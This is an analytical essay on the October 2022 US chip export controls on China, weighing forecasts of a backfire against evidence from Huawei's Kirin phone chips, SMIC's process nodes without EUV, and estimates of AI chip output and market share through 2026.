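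Wennink had commercial reasons to discourage further controls, since he was speaking while the Dutch government was negotiating and close to restricting more of ASML's sales to China. His interest may have been smaller than it looks, because a Citi analyst told Fortune (2023) that a ban on the most advanced DUV machines would not meaningfully change ASML's long-term growth. Well before the October 2022 controls, he had also predicted that China would eventually build its own tools, according to South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. His view was consistent, but he had a commercial interest then too, because ASML was already waiting for a Dutch licence to sell EUV machines to China.

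He also had to reassure shareholders. Sterling reported for Reuters that Wennink told an ASML annual meeting he was not worried that any rival was close to building a competing top-end machine. He was also telling governments that China would catch up, and the two statements are compatible only if catching up takes many years.

In May 2023, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that if China could not buy chips from the United States, "they'll just build it themselves" (Gordon, 2023, *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise*). He warned of enormous damage to American companies if the trade stopped. According to JW Insights, a trade publication, Huang said China made up about a third of the American tech industry's market. Without it, he argued, the industry would need a third less manufacturing capacity, and the new American fabs that Washington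 was subsidising would have no customers.

Nvidia itself depended somewhat less on China, which accounted for just over a fifth of its sales in the year to January 2023. When the interview appeared, the company was forecasting quarterly sales of $11 billion, more than 50 percent above what analysts expected, because data-centre owners were rushing to buy chips for AI. This suggests that the October 2022 controls had not yet done Nvidia serious damage. It does not refute Huang, because he was warning about losing the Chinese market altogether, and Nvidia was still selling the A800 there. Two years later, Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025) reported Huang's view that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to develop faster, though he was then judging his own forecast.

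Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates discussed US-China tensions with Rachman in *Bill Gates on Ukraine’s ‘shock to the system’*, a *Financial Times* podcast from early 2023. The Chinese-language site Wenxuecity reproduced the transcript as *盖茨:我认为美国永远无法阻止中国拥有强大的芯片*, a headline that gives his view that the United States will never be able to stop China from having powerful chips. Gates also said that anyone who expected a war within ten years should not warn China in advance that its chip supply would end, because the warning would give it a head start on making its own. He had no sales at stake comparable to Nvidia's or ASML's, but he wanted the two countries to cooperate on health and climate.

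### Forecasts in Chinese state media

Chinese state media stressed the harm the controls would do outside China. Fowdy (2022), in the *China Daily* article *Chip ban shows true face of US foreign policy*, predicted colossal damage to the industry's global supply chain. Beijing Review (2022) warned that the rules could cost American chipmakers billions of dollars if they failed to redesign their products as Nvidia had. In December, Beijing complained to the World Trade Organization that the controls threatened the stability of the global supply chain. It had an obvious political reason to make this argument, since companies and governments that feared for their own revenue would be less willing to join the controls.

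Chinese leaders called for greater self-reliance in science and technology at the Communist Party congress that October. They were stating a goal that China had pursued for years, so we can't infer from this whether they expected the controls to help them reach it.

### Does a speaker's interest settle the matter?

A forecaster's stake in the controls is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not make the forecast wrong. Wennink knew better than almost anyone how difficult lithography machines are to build, and Huang's job required him to keep track of Chinese rivals. The officials who designed the controls also had a stake, because they had a policy to defend, so if a stake disqualified the executives' forecasts, it would also disqualify the officials' confidence that the policy would work.

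When the controls came out, a US official told reporters that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time" unless other countries joined. No other country had joined by December, when Fortune (2022) quoted the remark. This prediction deserves more weight because the official had no reason to advertise a weakness in the policy, except possibly to put pressure on allies.

### What people worried about AI expected

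People who worked on catastrophic risks from AI began discussing the controls online within days. They disagreed about whether the controls would set Chinese AI back by years or decades, and one participant guessed a few years. China had some alternatives to Nvidia's chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910, which Chinese developers had used to train the language model CodeGeeX. But TSMC had made the Huawei chips in Taiwan, and US rules prevented it from making more.

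Some also expected the United States to lose the influence over Chinese AI that Khan had hoped to preserve. That loss matters more if dangerous AI systems are decades away than if they arrive within a few years, in which case delaying China's progress is more valuable.

They also disagreed about whether the controls made war more likely. Some thought they did, because two countries that trade less in vital goods each have less to lose from a conflict. But the evidence that economic ties prevent war is mixed. And if war is most likely when a rising power overtakes an established one, slowing China down could postpone the time of greatest risk.

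Some also feared that the controls would convince Beijing that it was in an AI arms race and lead it to put more money and talent into AI. China could do this even if its chip industry stagnated, for instance by spending more on algorithms or foreign data centres. On the other hand, some thought that having fewer leading developers, mostly in one country, would make AI easier to govern.

Lennart Heim made a more technical forecast in his June 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris. He argued that the controls would grow exponentially more effective, because chips improve and developers also use more of them. Suppose that each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last, and that the largest AI systems use twice as many chips each time. After $n$ generations, a developer that still has only the original chip needs

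$$2^n \times 2^n = 4^n$$

times as many chips as it started with. After four generations that is 256 times as many, compared with 16 times for a competitor using the newest chips. The restricted developer therefore needs 16 chips for each one that its competitor uses.

This assumes that China's chips never improve, which is exactly what the import-substitution argument disputes. If the chips that China can get become $g$ times faster with each generation, the number it needs for each of its competitor's chips is

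$$\left(\frac{2}{g}\right)^n$$

With $g = 1.5$, the figure after four generations is about 3 instead of 16. With $g = 2$, China keeps pace, and above 2 it catches up. Heim and the people who predicted a backfire therefore disagree mainly about how fast Chinese chips would improve once Chinese companies had to rely on them. Heim and Scharre both start from the fact that chips keep improving while the limit stays fixed, but Scharre worried that this would give China's suppliers a market.

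Heim did not think the rules were working this way yet, because Nvidia could keep making faster chips with slow links for China, as it had with the A800. He estimated that the slower links made it 10 or perhaps 30 percent harder to train a leading AI system, a penalty that a determined developer would accept. He thought the penalty might need to be tenfold or more.

The loophole left Chinese chip designers with little protection until BIS closed it in October 2023. For most of the controls' first year, then, neither the growing disadvantage Heim described nor the captive Chinese market Huang described had much chance to develop.

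On balance, Heim supported both stopping China from producing advanced chips and refusing to sell them to China, though he called the second more debatable and would have preferred a treaty. He hoped the controls would weaken the argument, common in Washington, that the United States could not slow down or regulate AI because of China. He also thought that reports of Chinese progress were often exaggerated and that censorship rules could slow Chinese AI companies even without the controls. If Chinese AI fell behind, that would therefore not prove that the controls had caused it.

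### Who thought the controls would work?

In Sheehan's account, the Biden administration was betting that China couldn't catch up however much money and effort it spent. Experts who spoke to Reuters in October 2022 gave reasons to expect this. They said Chinese toolmakers were four to five years behind foreign rivals, and they doubted that SMIC's 7-nanometre chips could become commercial products. SMIC could adjust its older machines to make some, but too many might be defective. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that a fully self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country at least $1 trillion up front.

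Later, in September 2023, Kevin Klyman of Harvard University told Fortune (2023) that getting foreign partners on board had gone "quite well" for the administration. He was judging progress so far, so his comment does not show whether the controls would achieve their aims.

### How many of the forecasts could fail?

The table below lists the predictions of a backfire and the related warnings. A dash marks a prediction without a date.

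| Who | When | Prediction | By when | What could be observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick and Sher, ChinaFile | September 2022 | US toolmakers lose research money; chipmakers may build fabs without US technology | — | Toolmakers' research budgets; such a fab |
| Commentator in Fortune | September 2022 | Controls may only slow China's advanced chips | — | Advanced chips from Chinese fabs |
| Citi | October 2022 | A possible "Sputnik moment" | — | A surge in Chinese chip spending |
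| Bateman | October 2022 | Decoupling spreads to other industries | — | New US restrictions on biotech, manufacturing and finance |
| Sheehan | October 2022 | Severe losses, then alternative suppliers, then possible independence | To 2025; 2026–32; after 2032 | Chips that Chinese fabs make; machines without US parts |
| People concerned with AI risk | October 2022 | Less US influence, a higher chance of war, a stronger Chinese AI drive | — | AI spending; talks on safety |
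| Fowdy | November 2022 | Colossal damage to the global chip supply chain | — | World chip output and sales |
| CNAS | January 2023 | Lost leverage and faster chip independence | — | Share of its AI chips that China makes |
| Wennink | January 2023 | China builds machines that rival ASML's | "Ultimately" | Such machines in mass production |
| Gates | Early 2023 | The US never stops China from having powerful chips | — | Chinese chips that match foreign ones |
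| Huang | May 2023 | China builds what it cannot buy; great damage to US firms | — | Chinese AI chip output; US firms' sales |
| East Asia Forum | June 2023 | China moves faster; others may do without US technology | "A few years" | Advanced tools or chips with no US technology |
| Scharre | 2023 | AI training suffers, but chip independence may come sooner | — | China's computing power; its reliance on imports |
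| ITIF | October 2023 | Earlier self-sufficiency; probable retaliation | — | Chinese measures against US firms |

Of these fourteen entries, only Sheehan's has a timetable specific enough to check. *East Asia Forum* gives a rough period for one of its claims. Most of the others predict something observable but set no deadline, so they can't be shown to be wrong. For example, a Chinese machine as good as ASML's would confirm Wennink's forecast whether it appeared in 2030 or 2060.

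Testing a prediction that uses a word such as "accelerate" also requires an estimate of China's progress without the controls, and none of the predictions in the table includes a figure for that. China's 70 percent target is a poor substitute, because the country was already far from meeting it. The estimate that Chinese toolmakers were four to five years behind is more useful. If they are now two years behind, they have narrowed the gap since the controls, though this alone would not show that the controls were the reason.

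Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus deal with part of this problem by asking for a probability, a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Wennink's claim might become "By the end of 2030, a Chinese fab will mass-produce 7-nanometre chips using only Chinese lithography machines." To measure whether forecasters expected a backfire, a platform would have needed two probabilities for this before October 2022, one with the controls and one without. A higher probability with the controls would have meant that forecasters expected them to help China. Only the forecast with the controls could later be checked, because the controls took effect.

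The predictions of success are not much more precise:

| Who | When | Prediction | By when | What could be observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration, as Sheehan describes its bet | October 2022 | Chinese chipmakers cannot catch up | — | The gap between Chinese and foreign fabs |
| Bresnick and Sher, ChinaFile | September 2022 | SMIC's 7-nanometre advance may be its last | — | A newer process node at SMIC |
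| Experts in Inquirer | October 2022 | SMIC's 7-nanometre chips are unlikely to be commercially viable | — | Such chips in a mass-market product |
| Heim | June 2023 | Controls become more effective as chips improve, if officials close the loopholes | Grows each year | The gap in computing power |

The doubts about SMIC had no date attached, but they were among the easiest predictions to check because a single product could contradict them. Less than a year after the controls, Huawei began selling a phone that tested those doubts.

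## Did Huawei's 2023 phone chip prove the forecasters right?

Huawei launched the phone, the Mate 60 Pro, on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, was visiting China. Huawei advertised satellite calls in the published specifications but gave no information about the power of the chip inside, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* says the phone returned Huawei to the 5G market after earlier US measures against the company had almost driven it out. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year.

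TechInsights took a Mate 60 Pro apart and published its findings within a day. The processor was the Kirin 9000S, which Huawei's HiSilicon designed and SMIC manufactured. To identify the process node, the analysts measured the spacing of the transistors and of the lowest layers of wiring. The spacing was tighter than in SMIC's 14-nanometre chips but wider than in other companies' 5-nanometre chips, so they classified the Kirin 9000S as a 7-nanometre chip. SMIC calls this process N+2, its second generation at that node. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* reports that no Chinese process this advanced had previously supported a full system-on-chip, which combines a phone's main functions on one piece of silicon.

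The experts who doubted in October 2022 that SMIC's 7-nanometre chips could become commercial products were proved wrong within a year. But the people who predicted a backfire made a different claim, that the controls would make China self-sufficient sooner.

Chinese state media declared that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights called the chip a great challenge to the countries restricting China and expected even tighter restrictions. BIS did tighten its rules in October 2023, although Nvidia's A800 also gave it a reason to. In September 2023 Raimondo told a House committee that her department had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. By April 2024 her argument had shifted from volume to quality. In an interview quoted in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process* (Manners, 2024), she said that the controls were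 working because the chip was "years behind" American ones.

### How a fab reaches 7 nanometres without EUV

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light. For parallel lines, the smallest pitch (the distance from one line to the next) in a single exposure is roughly

$$\text{pitch} = 2k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and $k_1$ depends on how aggressively engineers optimise the printing process. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres with an $NA$ of 1.35. With a $k_1$ of 0.28, close to the practical limit, the pitch is 80 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print much finer lines in one exposure.

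A fab without EUV has to build up the finest layers in several passes. It can expose the layer twice, printing every other line first and then the lines in between. The second exposure has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres, or the circuit fails. The other method gets several lines out of each printed one. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, examined cross-sections of a later SMIC chip at the research firm SemiAnalysis and worked out how the company probably made its transistor fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current:

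1. Print lines 128 nanometres apart with DUV light.
2. Coat them with a thin film, etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then remove the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the pattern now repeats every 64 nanometres.
3. Do the same again, using the walls as the lines. The pitch falls to 32 nanometres.

Further exposures then cut away the parts of the pattern that the circuit does not need.

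Every extra pass takes machine time and can introduce defects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chips go through 30 critical steps and each step ruins 1 percent of the remaining good chips. Then $0.99^{30}$, or 74 percent, survive. If each step ruins 2 percent, only 55 percent survive. The extra passes also require more deposition and etching, so a fab that lacks EUV machines depends even more on American toolmakers.

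TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines alone by 2018, five years before Huawei's phone chip. It adopted EUV later because the newer machines made production faster and more reliable.

### How many chips could SMIC make?

A teardown shows how a chip is built but not how many others the factory discarded. *Telecoms.com*'s report on the phone, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro confirmed to use Chinese made chips*, made this point at the time. Unnamed industry sources cited by CSIS put SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work, at roughly 50 percent in 2023. TSMC had reached 76 percent in its early 7-nanometre production in 2017. TSMC was not using EUV either, so the lack of EUV cannot explain the difference. SMIC's shorter experience with the process probably explains more of it.

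Estimates of capacity vary more widely, partly because SMIC can use many of the same machines for 14-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips. One of CSIS's sources put the two nodes together at 35,000 wafers a month in 2023, with about a third of that, or 11,700 wafers, going to 7-nanometre chips. Other sources expected the combined figure to reach 50,000 by the end of 2024. A Chinese brokerage had reported in 2020 that SMIC planned to make 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres alone, though it gave no date. With CSIS's figure of 550 phone chips per wafer, the lowest of these estimates gives

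$$11{,}700 \times 12 \times 550 \times 0.5 \approx 39 \text{ million chips a year}$$

That would have covered the roughly 20 million phones with the new chip that Huawei expected to sell in 2023, but not the 60 million that analysts with ties to its suppliers expected for 2024. Those would take about 18,200 wafers a month at the same yield.

A yield of 50 percent adds little to the cost of an expensive phone. CSIS assumed a price of $10,000 per wafer, about what Apple had paid TSMC for 7-nanometre production. At that price, each working chip costs $36, compared with $24 at TSMC's early yield. Huawei can absorb the extra $12, or the government can pay it. CSIS calculated that $4.2 billion a year would buy SMIC's entire planned 7-nanometre output. SMIC's real costs may be higher, but the experts who expected defects to keep such chips off the market seem to have underestimated what Huawei and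 Beijing would pay.

Later sales also weakened Raimondo's argument about volume. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* reports Huawei's October 2026 claim that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, or about 32 million a year if the count starts with the Mate 60 Pro. The figure is Huawei's own, and "products" may include more than phones, but production on that scale is hard to call a demonstration. The annual rate is still far below the number of phones Huawei sold in 2019.

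### SMIC started before the controls

The 7-nanometre chips that TechInsights reported in July 2022 were for bitcoin mining. SMIC made them with N+1, the predecessor of N+2, and may have been selling them for a year by then. A mining chip is easier to make than a phone processor because it does not need large blocks of dense memory. According to CSIS, SMIC's main obstacle to making more complex chips in 2021 was a lack of skill with its machines rather than a lack of machines. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020.

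Most of those machines came from abroad. SMIC had opened a 14-nanometre production line in 2019, and CSIS's sources said that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of such equipment at the next nodes. Under a December 2020 rule meant to keep SMIC from going below 14 nanometres, US officials were to refuse licences only for equipment "uniquely required" for advanced chips. Since almost every machine could also make older chips, they approved nearly $42 billion worth of licences for SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

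After October 2022, SMIC could still buy chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. China's imports of such equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from those two countries. Japan's restrictions took effect only in late July 2023, and the Dutch ones in September, after the phone had gone on sale.

CSIS reported that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre fab needs. China could therefore design and manufacture the phone chip itself, but it still needed foreign machines to do the manufacturing.

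It is less clear whether Huawei was self-sufficient in design software. CSIS thought Huawei had most likely used pirated American programs, because it had announced its own 14-nanometre tools only in March 2023. STEEL Team and colleagues take the Kirin 9000S and its successors as evidence that Huawei already had domestic tools. CSIS's timing argument is fairly persuasive for the Kirin 9000S but less so for chips Huawei designed years later.

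### Did the controls fail, help China or hold it back?

According to CSIS, the Biden administration wanted the October 2022 controls to stop Chinese fabs from advancing and also to push them back to a level before 14 nanometres by cutting off spare parts, maintenance and advice. This seems to have worked for a time on the memory chipmaker YMTC, which gave up plans for a 232-layer storage chip after the US government also blacklisted it. But SMIC still advanced. The controls therefore partly failed, though they did not necessarily backfire.

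The dates make it unlikely that the controls sped up the Kirin 9000S. SMIC had been developing the process for more than two years before the controls, and the phone came out less than eleven months after them. Import substitution did help in one respect. After Huawei, one of the world's best chip designers, lost access to TSMC in 2020, it had to work with SMIC, and the two companies could improve their products together in the way Sheehan had described. But Huawei lost access because of measures aimed at the company itself, not the October 2022 controls.

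The opposite view is that Western restrictions had limited how far China could progress, and that SMIC had now reached that limit. In their April 2020 paper, Khan and Flynn expected that if subsidies helped Chinese fabs to catch up, the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines would still keep those fabs from going beyond 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future. Their choice of 7 nanometres was reasonable because no major chipmaker had mass-produced 5-nanometre chips without EUV, even by the time CSIS wrote about the phone in 2023. The refusal mattered because SMIC had planned to develop a process for ASML's EUV machines with European laboratories, according to CSIS's sources.

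This prediction fits the Mate 60 Pro better than either the state media's claims of triumph or the doubts about SMIC. But the phone is little evidence of what the October 2022 controls did, because the causes of both the advance to 7 nanometres and the obstacle beyond it, including the Dutch refusal, predate them. The controls more likely affected how many wafers SMIC could process, how much each one cost and how soon the next node arrived.

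### Huawei's phone chips after 2023

SMIC did reach another node, though it took two more years and the step was small.

| Chip | Year | Phone | Manufacturer and process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 | 2020 | Mate 40 Pro | TSMC, 5 nm |
| Kirin 9000S | 2023 | Mate 60 Pro | SMIC N+2 |
| Kirin 9010 | 2024 | Pura 70 | SMIC N+2 |
| Kirin 9020 | 2024 | Mate 70 | SMIC N+2 |
| Kirin 9030 | 2025 | Mate 80 | SMIC N+3 |
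| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | Mate XT 2, Mate 90 Pro Max | Two stacked layers, SMIC N+3 and N+2 |

The 2023 chip used a less advanced process node than the one TSMC had made for Huawei three years earlier. Sohail reported in *Huawei’s Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced* that TechInsights had again found SMIC's 7-nanometre process in the later Kirin 9010.

China had blacklisted TechInsights by the time the Kirin 9030 appeared in late 2025, as *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* recounts, but the firm still obtained a phone containing the chip. Its report *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the new process and judged it significantly less scaled than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, the firm's *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) used more favourable-sounding wording, describing its performance as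 approaching the 5-nanometre class.

Measurements by STEEL Team and colleagues support the cautious version. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. The researchers estimate that SMIC would need about 138 million to match TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, but SMIC needs quadruple patterning to make them, while double patterning is enough for the corresponding layer in N6. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes a TechInsights analyst who expected this to cause significant yield problems.

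SMIC has gone slightly beyond 7 nanometres without EUV, which contradicts Bresnick and Sher's suggestion in 2022 that its first 7-nanometre process might be its last advance. Khan and Flynn's predicted ceiling has been more accurate, but going past it seems increasingly expensive rather than impossible. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process with DUV machines if it used quadruple patterning on more layers and accepted higher costs and a greater risk of defects.

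The distance from the leading fabs depends on the node:

| Node | First mass production anywhere | SMIC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2014 | 2019 | 5 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 or 2022 for mining chips, 2023 for phones | 3 to 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | Not reached by the Kirin 9050 Pro | At least 6 years |

In 2023, CSIS concluded that the gap had shrunk. That was reasonable if one counted from the mining chip, but SMIC has fallen further behind at the next node, and TSMC has moved on to 3 and 2 nanometres. STEEL Team and colleagues conclude that China is not closing the gap with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. In their comparison, the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on 1 watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core designs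 rather than SMIC's process.

### Two layers instead of a smaller one

Huawei took a different approach with the Kirin 9050 Pro, which it announced on 7 September 2026. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), this was the first new Kirin chip in six years that the company had presented at a flagship phone launch. Huawei stacked two pieces of silicon in the processor and spread the main parts of the circuit over both. Signals travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across, which saves time and power.

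Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reported Huawei's claim that LogicFolding raised transistor density by 55 percent without a new process node. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives the densities before and after as about 155 million and 238 million transistors per square millimetre. These figures are not comparable with TSMC's because, as STEEL Team and colleagues explain, Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers but only the area that the stack covers. Each of the two layers therefore averages about 119 million per square millimetre, less than the previous chip's single layer.

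There is less independent evidence about this chip than about the earlier ones. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an analysis by the technology channel Geekerwan, which had a laboratory cut the chip open. Geekerwan concluded that the computing layer was made on N+3 and the cache memory layer on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. If the analysis is right, SMIC's most advanced process in late 2026 was the same one it had been using a year earlier.

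The stacking seems to have helped the finished product. IT之家 cites an estimate from the research firm Bernstein that Huawei's phone chips are now about three years behind Apple's, compared with four for the previous generation. Huawei can gain on Apple even while SMIC makes no progress, at least until the heat and the cost of bonding two layers become too great. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) notes that the new chip is only in the Pro Max, not in the ordinary Mate 90 or the Mate 90 Pro. IT之家 reports that an analyst suspects too few of the finished stacks work for Huawei to put them in every model.

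### Is a phone evidence of self-sufficiency?

A phone on sale is good evidence of the most advanced chip a country can make, but poor evidence of where the phone's other parts came from. The Mate 60 Pro contained memory from the South Korean company SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating how its chips got into the phone. STEEL Team and colleagues found Samsung memory in the Mate 80 Pro. Some of the more expensive Pro Max phones had memory from the Chinese company CXMT, so Huawei had begun to replace imported memory too.

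In September 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (Amir, 2026) reported Huawei's statement that the Kirin 9050 Pro has no American components. That could be true even if SMIC made the chip entirely on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, SMIC's N+3 process uses a mixture of equipment that SMIC bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. Whether this supports the forecasts of self-sufficiency depends on how large the Chinese share of the equipment is, and whether SMIC could keep production going as the imported machines wear out.

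Phone chips are also unusually well suited to an immature process because they are small. The Kirin 9000S measures 107 square millimetres, and a wafer holds hundreds of them, so a stray defect ruins a small fraction of the output. An AI chip can be several times larger. With the same number of defects per wafer, SMIC would lose a much greater share of its AI chips, which were the main focus of the October 2022 controls.

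## Can China now make the AI chips it needs?

China makes many more AI chips than it did in 2022, and Chinese companies now supply about half of those sold in the country. But Huawei, the largest of them, will probably produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly with foreign components. Chinese developers also still buy American chips when they can. The forecast of faster self-sufficiency therefore looks much more accurate about growth and market share than about China's ability to meet its own demand.

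### Sales and market share

Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the October 2022 controls by its own estimate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports the research firm IDC's count of shipments to Chinese data centres in 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports IDC's count for the first half of 2026.

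| Supplier | Shipped in 2025 | Share | Shipped January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |

The approximate figures for 2026 come from each company's share of a market of about 2 million chips (678,000 ÷ 0.34).

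Chinese companies' AI chip shipments have grown fast. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also shipped more. Cambricon shipped nearly as many chips in those six months as in all of 2025. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* counts only high-end chips and forecasts 2.12 million from Chinese companies in 2026, up 136 percent. That would still be only about 13 percent of the world market. China Money Network put Huawei's chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and expected about $12 billion in 2026.

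Total shipments of 2 million chips in six months matched the 2025 pace of 4 million a year, so Chinese designers were mainly replacing Nvidia's lost shipments. They may not have replaced all of them. Nvidia's shipments in the half-year were about 530,000 lower than a year before, and Huawei's were at most 270,000 higher. Jensen Huang has complained that Washington forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If the market is that large, Huawei is getting less than a quarter of it, even if all of its chip revenue comes from AI chips.

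*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put Chinese chips' share of the country's AI chip market above half in July. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports that analysts expect the share to go much higher. But falling imports raise that share even if China's own output doesn't grow.

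Counting chips can also understate the computing power of the Chinese ones. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, does arithmetic more than five times faster than the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, although the H20 has fast memory and runs finished AI models well. IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent, or whether it counts the B200 and B300, two much stronger chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Its total of 2.2 million Nvidia chips for 2025 also looks high, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips worldwide that year. IDC is probably counting some weaker cards that Epoch AI leaves out.

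### Converting chips to computing power

To compare different chips, analysts express them as multiples of one well-known model, usually Nvidia's H100 from 2022 or its B300 from 2025:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{speed of the chip}}{\text{speed of an H100}}$$

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion, roughly half as many. The older 910C comes to about three quarters of an H100, so the new chip is weaker on paper than the one it replaces. This comparison slightly understates the 950, because it handles 8-bit numbers directly and the 910C cannot. But the total computing power of the chips Huawei ships is growing more slowly than the number of chips.

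In a widely circulated comparison, Feith (2026) put American production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, 43 to 111 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. He gave these numbers in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, and took them from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). Saif Khan, who had earlier proposed the equipment controls, wrote that paper with colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The American figure covers every American chip designer, including Google and Amazon, not just Nvidia.

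In October 2025, IFP forecast the ratio of American to Huawei AI chip production in 2026. It estimated that Nvidia's customers would have 3.34 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumed that this stock would grow by a factor of 2.3 in a year, to 7.68 million. IFP took the difference, 4.34 million, as Nvidia's production for 2026. Nvidia uses about 63 percent of TSMC's capacity for packaging AI chips, so IFP divided by 0.63 to get the total for all American firms. Huawei's range comes from two outside forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall to 62,000 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, and Bloomberg expected it to rise to 160,000. On these figures, Nvidia alone would produce between 27 and 70 times as much as Huawei.

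Other estimates are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called double the highest public estimate, and 2 million in 2026. Even so, it projected that Huawei would produce only 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. The 2025 assumption was about right. IDC counted 812,000 chips, so Huawei did much better than most analysts had expected but still had only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared all American firms with all Chinese ones and put the American lead at no less than 20 times in 2025 and 50 times in 2026.

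Epoch AI made its estimate during 2026, when it had more evidence about Huawei's actual products. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

| Estimate for 2026 | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | All US firms | Huawei | 43 to 111 |
| IFP | Nvidia | Huawei | 27 to 70 |
| IFP | All US firms | All Chinese firms | 41 |
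| Carnegie Endowment | All US firms | All Chinese firms | At least 50 |
| CFR | Nvidia | Huawei | 25 |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia | Huawei | 26 |

At IFP's rate of about 3.8 H100s per B300, Epoch AI's figure for Huawei equals about 230,000 B300-equivalents, well above the top of IFP's range. Most of the difference probably comes from the Ascend 950PR, a chip without high-bandwidth memory that the earlier forecasts left out. Excluding that chip, Epoch AI's estimate would be about 130,000. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that CNAS averaged several forecasts and got 390,000 H200-equivalents, or about 100,000 B300s.

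Epoch AI's number could still be too high, because Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year and would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. But even at the upper end of its margin of error, Epoch AI puts Huawei at no more than 6 percent of Nvidia. IFP and CFR both argue for keeping the controls, so they have a reason to stress China's weakness, but the gap is so wide that a large error in their numbers would not change the conclusion.

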